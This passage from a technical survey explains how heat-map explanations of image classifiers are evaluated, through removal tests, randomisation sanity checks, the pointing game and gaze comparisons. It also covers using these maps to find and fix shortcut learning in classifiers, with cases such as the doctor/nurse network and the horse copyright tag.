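Retraining creates another problem, because the holes themselves can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a photo. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked region leaves a hole on the object's side. The retrained network can infer the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map looks useless.

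Birchfield's classifier of cats and cars would have the same problem, because greying out the white square in the car photos leaves a grey square in the same corner, which predicts "car" just as well.

Rong and colleagues express the problem with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask that shows which pixels are missing, and x′ the photo after removal and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

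The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the holes. The third would cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the photo, as with a solid grey fill.

RemOve And Debias (ROAD) fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the outline of the holes is hard to see. With this fill, MoRF and LeRF ranked the methods much more consistently, whereas earlier tests had often given contradictory rankings. Retraining also no longer made a significant difference, so ROAD leaves it out, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

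### Blurring a map improves its score

Even with a better fill, a heat map can score higher without containing more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heat maps and tested them again. Blurring uses neither the photo nor the network, so it can't add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

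A small example from their proof shows how a test can give a higher score to an uninformative map than to a correct one. Each image has two random pixels, and the label is the first pixel. If a network relies on the second pixel and a map correctly marks it, removing that pixel leaves the first, which still gives the label, so the map gets a bad score. A fixed map that marks the first pixel for every network gets a perfect score.

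In real photos, compact holes probably destroy more information than scattered ones. Song and colleagues removed half of each CUB-200 bird photo at random, without using the network to choose the pixels. After retraining, the accuracy was 0.71 when the missing pixels were scattered and 0.28 when they formed a single rectangle.

This affects the comparison of Grad-CAM with pixel maps, because Grad-CAM maps are already smooth. When Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR, Grad-CAM did slightly better than their sharper bottleneck maps, and smoothing the bottleneck maps closed the gap. The same problem casts doubt on the result that gradient methods do worse than random, because those methods scatter their highest scores over single pixels. A fair control has to remove regions of the same shape as those removed using the map.

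### A breast MRI classifier under four fills

The choice of fill for the removed parts can decide whether any method looks useful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of heat map on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways: filling them with black, white or the darkest value in each scan, or masking attention so that the transformer skipped them. The black and white values were outside the range of the real scans. A convolutional network like VGG-16 can't skip patches through attention masking.

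The table gives deletion scores on 116 test scans. Lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with the gradients of the target class's score.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
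| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With the black fill, all the methods score about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. With attention masking, HiResCAM beats the random order by 0.095 and Grad-CAM by 0.176. A study that used only the black fill would have concluded that none of the maps worked. The order of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changes with the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so their order means little.

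A map's score can also depend on whether the map is specific to a class. Some methods, such as plain attention maps, produce the same map for a scan whatever the class. To compare them fairly with class-specific methods, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. However, the averaged maps also used absolute slopes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

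They did not vary two other choices that they list as affecting the result, the patch size and whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class must have mattered for this classifier, because it was right on only 57% of the scans. If the true class starts with a probability of 0.1, the area under its deletion curve will probably be small for any map.

In Schulz and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, tile size changed which of two methods scored higher. The bottleneck led Guided Grad-CAM by 0.572 to 0.565 with 8×8 tiles, but trailed it by 0.571 to 0.577 with 14×14 tiles. Papers often rank methods on differences this small.

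### A protocol for VGG-16

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing heat maps on a trained VGG-16.

1. Fix the class before making any maps. Use the predicted class for both the map and the curve, and report wrong predictions separately.
2. Divide the photo into 14×14 tiles of 16×16 pixels and add up each map's scores within each tile, so that region maps and pixel maps compete at the same resolution. Repeat the test with a second tile size.
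3. Remove the tiles in both orders, 5% of the photo at a time.
4. Use two fills, such as the average colour and ROAD's neighbour-based fill. Trust a ranking only if it holds under both.
5. Run the same test with the tiles in random order, several times per photo. For smooth maps, add a control that removes compact blocks of the same size at random places.
6. Include the plain sum of the feature maps, which ignores the class, as another control.
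7. Report the gap between each map and the controls with a confidence interval over the photos, and use photos that played no part in tuning any method.

Testing with two removal orders, two fills and 20 steps takes about 80 runs of the network per map and photo, far fewer than RISE needs to make a single map. Full ROAR is worth the computation mainly for questions about the dataset, such as how well a network can predict the label without the marked pixels.

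A map that happens to fall on the object can pass removal tests even if it depends little on the trained weights, so it makes sense to add a test that replaces those weights with random ones. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran both kinds of test on Grad-CAM maps from a small network that recognises hand signs.

The same idea works for a single photo. If a map of "racket" marks a region of 20 tiles, we can cover that region and record the drop in probability, then do the same for regions of the same shape at 100 other places. If the marked region causes a larger drop than at least 95 of the others with each of the two fills, the network probably depends on the marked region.

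## Testing a map against random weights and marked regions

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing whether a map depends on what a network has learned by replacing the trained weights with random ones, or training on shuffled labels, and seeing whether the map changes. If the "racket" map looks the same for VGG-16 and for a copy of it with random weights, the map can't explain why VGG-16 chose "racket".

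### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test compares two maps of the same photo, one from the trained network and one from a copy in which random numbers replace some or all of the weights. Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the last layer first, then those of the last two, and so on back to the first layer. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which was randomised in 17 steps.

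The label test compares maps from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only memorise these labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The test used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes).

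They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the covariance of the scores in small patches at the same place in both maps.
- Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) summarise the directions of the edges in each map, and the measure is the correlation between the two summaries.

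Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both the random-weight and shuffled-label tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. Its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

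Edges can appear in a heat map even when the network is untrained. Suppose one random 3×3 filter slides over a greyscale image, a ReLU removes the negative responses, and the score is the sum of the rest. The slope of the score at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive response. In an even area all nine respond alike, so the slope is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge the pattern of responses changes, so the slope changes and the edge shows up in the map.

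For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the map still scored high on SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same happened with the simpler method of multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

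Suppose four pixels have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The trained network's slopes are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the random network's are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Multiplying values by slopes gives scores of (1, −2, 4, −8) and (−1, −2, 4, 8). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2, but between their absolute values it is 1. Because every slope here is +1 or −1, the photo alone determines the size of each score, and the network determines only the sign. A picture that shows absolute values would look the same for both networks.

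### Why a method can fail for other reasons

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a random-weights test depends on the task as well as the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method depends fully on the network. ImageNet photos, which often show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

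They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one, each image joins two small ImageNet photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label comes from the photo that belongs to a chosen group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on this task to an accuracy of about 77%. Input gradients and guided backpropagation both marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photos for a random ResNet-18 and for one without the fine-tuning. Guided backpropagation also passed on MNIST when the task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

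Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with maps that don't depend on it. But they argue that a careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that a failure on ImageNet or MNIST can be caused by the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and removal tests rank methods very differently. Guided backpropagation does worse than input gradients and Integrated Gradients in the weight test. But when the researchers replaced parts of the photos with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than those two methods.

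One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical patches give 1. If the scores are random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent pass. A program that ignored both the photo and the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore do very well. Input gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, and this helps them in the test.

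Randomising only the weights near the output also preserves much of a network's behaviour. Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16 after layer 12. Before and after, their LRP maps marked the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a golf ball, and left a lake and a lawn mostly dark. If the early layers don't respond to the lake, later layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights are. A faithful map should then leave the lake dark both times, which makes the two maps similar.

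The effect can be stronger in networks with connections that carry values past a layer. Randomising a single layer of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with the original ones. If the network's output hardly changes, a faithful map should hardly change either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. Their conclusion is convincing, because a method can score lower when its map correctly stays almost the same.

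### Repairing the test

The similarity measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the method. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) completely randomised a vision transformer's weights and compared its built-in maps before and after. The overlap between the highest-scored 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what two unrelated maps would give, but the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, close to the maximum of 1. Cosine similarity stays high for smooth maps without negative scores because their common background dominates it. For example, the maps (5, 5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 5) peak at opposite ends but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

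Studies also differ in what they randomise. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, along with the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* kept the trained settings of those layers in its cascade on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over several slightly altered copies of the photo before comparing, which reduces the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and instead uses entropy to compare the map's complexity before and after all the model's weights are randomised.

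Efficient MPRT should remove the advantage of pure noise, which is as disordered before randomisation as after it. However, it can't detect a change in position alone. If the bright spot moved from the racket to the net and kept its shape, the map's entropy would stay the same, although the explanation would be different.

The original test can still detect a method that ignores a network's last layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, which are fully connected and hold about 90% of its weights. SplitLRP's maps stayed practically identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99.

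Randomising only the fully connected layers would not change the 2017 heat map of Babiker and Goebel, computed with the printed formula, because the map is a plain sum of feature maps from an earlier layer. Randomising the whole network at once would change the feature maps and so the heat map, which could then pass the test. It is therefore worth randomising the fully connected layers on their own first.

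### What a pass shows

Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map can still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey call the tests of Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes, yet its maps for their masked VGG-16 highlighted a zone that the network cannot use. Grad-CAM can pass and still make this error because randomizing the network's weights changes how much weight Grad-CAM gives each feature map, but Grad-CAM still applies a single weight to every cell of that feature map.

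In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran both kinds of test on a small plant-disease classifier that is right on 99.52% of its test photos. When they gave random weights to its output layers and last stage, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform, which is a clear pass. They then deleted pixels from 200 photos in the order of the maps' scores. The area under the deletion curve was 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.225 for a random order. Lower is better, so the maps did worse than chance. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM did slightly better than chance, with 0.932 against 0.902.

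Mandal and colleagues explain the poor deletion result by the size of the leaf, which fills most of the photo and shows signs of disease in many places. The random control may also have been unfair to the maps. Removing scattered pixels adds something like noise to the photo, and the network is very sensitive to noise. Its accuracy was 20.16% at the strongest noise level they tried. A control that removed compact blocks would show whether the comparison was unfair. Either way, the randomisation test could not have revealed the problem.

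Poolpol and colleagues also cite work showing that tiny changes to a photo can alter its map without changing the prediction.

### The pointing game

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with a region that people have marked. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the simplest score, the pointing game, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They gave the method the name of an object in the photo and counted a hit if the map's highest point lay on that object. They allowed a 15-pixel margin around the object so that coarse maps could compete fairly. The score is the hit rate averaged over the object categories.

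Their own method, Excitation Backprop, passes scores back from the output through positive weights only. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which removes evidence that the class shares with others. The table gives their results for VGG-16, in per cent, on photos from PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO. In the difficult photos, the named object covers less than a quarter of the image and there is at least one other kind of object.

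| Where the point comes from | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Input gradients | 76.0 | 56.8 | 37.1 | 30.7 |
| Deconvnet | 75.5 | 52.8 | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| Excitation Backprop | 76.9 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 80.0 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 44.2 |

Always pointing at the centre scores 69.5% on VOC, because people tend to put their subject there. Input gradients score 76.0%, only 6.5 points better than this method, which uses no network. LRP, tested on a different network, an improved version of AlexNet, scored 68.1%, slightly worse than pointing at the centre.

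Selvaraju and colleagues changed the scoring so that a method could also lose points for marking objects that were not in the photo. They made maps for a network's top five guesses and let a method reject a guess if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting an object that was not in the photo counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive Excitation Backprop scored 60.30% on a GoogLeNet trained further on COCO.

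Those figures are mainly of historical interest, and they need a baseline. If a photo contains two of the five guessed objects, a method that rejects all five guesses scores 60% without locating anything.

The highest point is also a very small part of a map. Iwana and colleagues used a stricter version of the test that counts more of the highlighted pixels, up to a chosen share of the map's total score. Softmax-Gradient LRP did best among the LRP methods, but Guided Grad-CAM beat it when the share was below 67%.

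The best map from a given method can also depend on the localisation score. Contrastive Excitation Backprop did best at pointing, but when Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around whole objects on ImageNet, its error was 57.0%, against 38.7% for plain Excitation Backprop. The contrastive maps usually highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, which is enough to score a hit at pointing but not to draw a box around the whole object.

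### Chance levels for a lesion

The score of an uninformative map depends on the size of the marked region, so two results can't be compared without knowing the chance score for each. Suppose a breast covers 200 cm² of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist has outlined a round lesion. A peak counts as a hit if it lies within 5 mm of the lesion, and each map puts 8% of its total score inside the outline.

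| | Small lesion | Large lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the lesion | 2 cm² (1% of the breast) | 16 cm² (8% of the breast) |
| Area that counts as a hit | 5.3 cm² | 23.9 cm² |
| Hits by a random peak | 2.6% | 12% |
| Share of the map's score inside the lesion | 8% | 8% |
| Score per cm² in the lesion, relative to the rest | 8.6 times | 1 time |

A method that hits 12% of such large lesions does no better than a random peak, but hitting 12% of the small ones would be more than four times the chance level. The share of the score inside the lesion also depends on lesion size. Both maps put 8% of their score inside the lesion, but a uniform map would put 1% in the small lesion and 8% in the large one.

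We can correct for this by dividing the average score inside the lesion by the average score outside it and taking the base-2 logarithm. The result is 3.1 bits for the small lesion and 0 for the large one. Jaheen (2026) calls this measure energy lift in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, and first mixes in 1% of a uniform map so that the result stays finite if the lesion gets no score. A uniform map gives 0 bits whatever the lesion's size, but the correction is incomplete because the highest possible result still rises as lesions get smaller.

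### KL divergence between a map and human gaze

A map of where people looked can also serve as the reference, in place of a marked region. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded ten students with eye-tracking glasses as they viewed each of 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other places for ten seconds. They drew a small disc at every point where a student looked, blurred the resulting map with a Gaussian of 30 pixels and averaged the ten students' maps.

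They compared these gaze maps with predictions by vision-language models. GPT-4o, for example, listed 20 to 25 points where it expected people to look, with a weight for each, and a program turned them into a map. These maps predict where people look rather than explain a model's decision post hoc, but the same scoring works for any heat map. GPT-4o's average KL divergence from the gaze maps was 1.766, with a standard deviation of 0.844.

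That number is hard to interpret without a chance level. In the earlier strip of four cells with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, moving the peak by one cell gave a divergence of 1.17 nats. A uniform map is only 0.45 nats from the same strip, so a map whose peak is off by one cell scores worse than an uninformative one. Spreading the misplaced peak evenly over the first two cells, to give (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), lowers the divergence to 0.25 nats.

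Blurring can therefore greatly improve the score, and Wang and Vallejo blurred the models' maps twice as widely as the gaze maps. This may partly explain why the measures disagreed about the best model. GPT-4o came closest to human gaze by KL divergence, while Gemini Pro did best on the other three measures. Anyone who reports a KL divergence between maps should also report it for a uniform map and a central blob, and use the same blur throughout.

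Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with human attention, using a network that answers questions about photos. Over 1,374 question-photo pairs, the maps had a weak rank correlation of 0.136 with the places where people looked, compared with zero for random maps.

### Why good localisation does not prove faithfulness

A map can score above chance by highlighting the places where people expect the evidence, even if the network uses something else. Jaheen cites a study in which a single map of typical lesion positions, used for every patient, outscored the maps of trained classifiers, although it can't explain a classifier.

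Bad localisation is equally weak evidence against a map. Zhang and colleagues' method marked the tap for "sink", probably because taps and sinks appear together in the training photos. The pointing game counts this as a miss even if the network used the tap to recognise the sink, as VGG-16 used the mouse to recognise a mousetrap.

A localisation score alone can't distinguish an unfaithful map from a faithful map of a network that uses the wrong evidence. To tell them apart, we also have to test whether the network relies on the marked region.

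### An audit of mammography classifiers

Jaheen's audit combines these tests. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. If heat maps are also worse in dense breasts, they are least reliable for the patients whose images are hardest to read.

The audit used 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, from 751 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the lesions. Of these views, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 showed non-dense breasts. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and explained each view with a network that had not been trained on that patient's images. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a blurred window.

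Grad-CAM's peak hit the lesion in 44% of the dense breasts and 58% of the others. A random peak would hit 1.2 percentage points more often in dense breasts, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The table shows the difference for each method, which is negative when the maps were worse in dense breasts. The adjusted columns compare views with similar lesions and images.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Energy lift (bits) | Energy lift, adjusted (bits) |
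|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in the dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. Most of the remaining lesions were masses, or solid lumps. With these proportions, a method that hit 70% of masses and 40% of calcifications at every breast density would hit about 52% of the lesions in dense breasts and 60% in the others. That 8-point gap would come from the mix of lesions, not from density itself.

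Adjusting for this case mix, which also includes lesion size and breast size, removed 81% of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54% for occlusion. It removed 45% to 64% of the gaps in hits. Lesion type accounted for most of the change in energy lift, since calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses.

It may not be right to remove all of this. Dense tissue may hide masses, so that radiologists find mostly calcifications. The difference in lesion type would then be an effect of density. Adjusting only for breast size, the angle of the view and signs of which scanner took the image left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. The right figure therefore lies between −0.15 and −0.51 bits, depending on how much of the difference in lesion type is due to density.

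After the full adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in energy lift, and most of it came from EfficientNet, where the gap was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50. When Jaheen let the effects of lesion type and the other factors differ between the three methods, the model fitted the data better, and all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and not significant. The evidence that density makes maps worse for comparable lesions is therefore weak.

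Three controls help to show where the unadjusted gaps come from:

- **Random weights.** Jaheen replaced the learned weights of the networks with random ones, for Grad-CAM on all the classifiers and for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. The gap between dense and non-dense breasts disappeared, so it depends on what the networks learned.
- **An image-only map.** This map uses no classifier and marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. The gaps of all three methods were larger than this, but only the excess for occlusion remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.
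- **Reliance on the lesion.** Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measured how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the logit scale before adjustment and 0.24 after it.

If a classifier relies more on other tissue in a dense breast, a heat map that peaks outside the cancer may be a faithful map of a worse classifier. The classifiers were less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) of 0.755 against 0.820. A test with ROAD found that the maps marked pixels that mattered to the classifier in 94% to 99% of the views, with no significant gap after adjustment. Better heat maps would not solve this part of the problem, because the fault lies in the classifiers.

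The images were digitised films from one collection, and each contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the audit did not cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely. Retraining the networks from different random starting points changed Grad-CAM's adjusted gap about as much as switching to another kind of network did. For similar audits, Jaheen recommends reporting the gap before and after adjustment, separately for each classifier, together with the three controls.

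## Using heat maps to find and fix errors in a classifier

Jaheen's audit found that some of the problems with mammogram heat maps came from the classifiers. A heat map can help someone find the cause of such a fault, which is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real link to it, like the white square in Birchfield's car photos.

### The procedure

Debugging a classifier with heat maps takes six steps.

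1. Collect errors. Run the classifier on labelled photos and list the wrong predictions with their probabilities. Add some confident correct predictions from the training set, because a network with a shortcut gets most of those photos right.
2. Map the predicted class and the true class for each photo, with the same method and settings, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for VGG-16's mistakes. A contrastive map helps if the two classes look alike.
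3. Form a hypothesis that names a visible feature and predicts an effect. "The network uses the background" is too vague. "Removing the net lowers the probability of 'racket' more than removing an equal area of grass" is something a person can check.
4. Edit images to test it. Remove the feature from photos that have it, add it to photos that lack it, and make a control edit of the same size elsewhere. The choice of fill matters here as much as in any removal test.
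5. Change the training data or the way the network trains.
6. Measure accuracy again on groups of photos where the suspected cue is absent or goes with the wrong class.

Step 6 is easy to skip because the ordinary validation score usually looks good. With two classes and a cue that is either present or absent, the photos fall into four groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them.

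*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example of a classifier that relied on the background. The images showed a small square on a plain background, and the label depended on whether the square was dark or bright. In 98% of the training and validation images, the brightness of the background also indicated the label. A ResNet-18 scored 97.5% on the validation images but 51.1% on a test set with four groups of equal size, and 1.8% on its worst group. A network that used only the background would score 98% on the validation images and 50% on the test set, so this one had learned almost nothing about the square.

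### Doctors and nurses

The best-known repair of this kind was to a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, which Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned to tell doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 photos for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on validation photos from the same search engine but scored only 82% at test time.

Grad-CAM maps marked people's faces and hair. The errors fitted that pattern, since the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues then counted the training photos and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, or about 195 male doctors, 55 female doctors and 17 or 18 male nurses. Classifying by gender alone would be right on 85.5% of these photos, but on only half of a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

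The researchers added photos of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photos per class the same and trained the network again. The new network scored 90% on a gender-balanced test set, and its heat maps also changed. On one photo of a nurse that both networks labelled correctly, the old network's map marked the face, while the new network's map marked the short sleeves. On a photo of a doctor that the old network had called a nurse, the new network's map marked the white coat and the stethoscope.

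Selvaraju and colleagues did not test the network on edited images. A highlighted face in a heat map shows where the evidence was, but a person has to guess what it was. The network might have used glasses, a surgical mask or the framing of the head. The errors on female doctors and male nurses, and the gain after rebalancing, support the gender hypothesis better than the maps do. But the added photos may also have helped by bringing in more varied clothes and settings. Covering the faces, and then covering equal areas elsewhere, would have been a more direct test.

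They also don't report accuracy for each group. A score of 82% could mean 95% on male doctors and female nurses and 69% on female doctors and male nurses, or it could mean much more even results. The rise to 90% doesn't show how much of any gap between the groups remains.

### When the photo does not contain the cause

In the doctor and nurse case, a heat map could mark the cue because every photo had a face in it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a case where the cue was missing from the misclassified photos. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after putting a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep. The test photos had no squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows.

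The Grad-CAM map of one such error marked the sheep. It could not have marked the square, because the photo didn't contain one. Someone who examined only errors might conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but had trouble classifying sheep.

Bacha and George therefore map the training photos instead. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for the test photo and for each training photo, and take the cosine of the angle between the test photo's gradient and each training photo's gradient. If the cosine is positive, a small training step on that training photo would also lower the loss on the test photo. The derivative of the cosine with respect to each pixel of the training photo gives a pixel map. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training photos were sheep with red squares, and the maps marked the squares.

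Researchers tested the maps by keeping the 20% of pixels that a map scored highest in a training photo, filling in the rest with the average colour and training the network for one step on the result. The loss on the test photo fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This test used a small network and tiny CIFAR-10 photos. On VGG-16, each gradient has 138 million entries, so comparing one error with all of ImageNet would take a lot of computation.

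An easier way to catch the red square is to make ordinary maps of training photos that the network labels correctly, so step 1 includes these photos.

### The horse and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, that was good at recognising horses. Its heat maps, made with LRP, often marked a copyright tag near the bottom edge of the photo. About a fifth of the horse photos had the tag, probably because they came from one photographer's collection.

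Editing the photos tested whether the classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. The classifier stopped labelling a horse photo "horse" when the tag was removed, and it labelled a photo of a car "horse" when the tag was pasted onto it. This is much stronger evidence than the heat maps because it shows that adding or removing the tag changed the answer. The classifier was an older Fisher vector model, not a convolutional network, but any network trained on those photos could have learned to use the same tag.

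Clever Hans, in their title, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Finding the tag by hand means looking through the maps until a pattern appears, and most maps look sensible because most photos have no tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from the same researchers, sorts the maps first. Delzer and Bender describe how it works.

1. Compute a heat map with LRP for every photo of one class, and shrink the maps to make the comparison faster and less sensitive to small shifts.
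2. Connect each map to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), so it is close to 1 for similar maps and close to 0 for different ones.
3. Put the links in a matrix S, and the sum of each row in a diagonal matrix D. Compute L = I − D⁻¹S and take the few eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
4. Give each map the coordinates that these eigenvectors assign to it. Group the maps with a clustering algorithm, or plot them with t-SNE and look for groups by eye.
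5. Look at a few photos from each group and decide whether the marked feature is a legitimate one.

The eigenvectors of L separate groups of maps. If the maps fall into two sets with no links between them, L has two independent eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. Both are constant within each set, so all the maps in a set land on a single point. If a few weak links join the sets, the points in each set spread out a little, but the two sets usually stay apart.

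For the horses, Lapuschkin and colleagues found one group of maps that marked the horse and rider, one that marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two that marked the tag. The tag maps formed two groups because the tag appeared in different places in portrait and landscape photos, and SpRAy compares maps cell by cell.

### Five corrections compared

There are many ways to remove a shortcut once it has been found. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of them on ResNet-18 networks that had all learned a shortcut.

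| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of photos from each group | Group labels for some photos |
| Group DRO | Continues training the whole network, with more weight on groups that have a high loss | Group labels for all photos |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the values of one layer | Cue labels for some photos |
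| RR-ClArC | Continues training, with a penalty if the score changes along the cue's direction | Cue labels for some photos |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds generated photos in which only the cue differs | A teacher who can label the generated photos |

P-ClArC replaces each vector a with a − v(v·(a − z)), where v is a vector of length 1 that points in the cue's direction and z is the average value vector of photos without the cue. With v = (0, 1), z = (2, 1) and a = (3, 5), the result is (3, 1). The second number now equals the average for photos without the cue, and the first is unchanged. If the second number also carried evidence for the class, the network loses that evidence.

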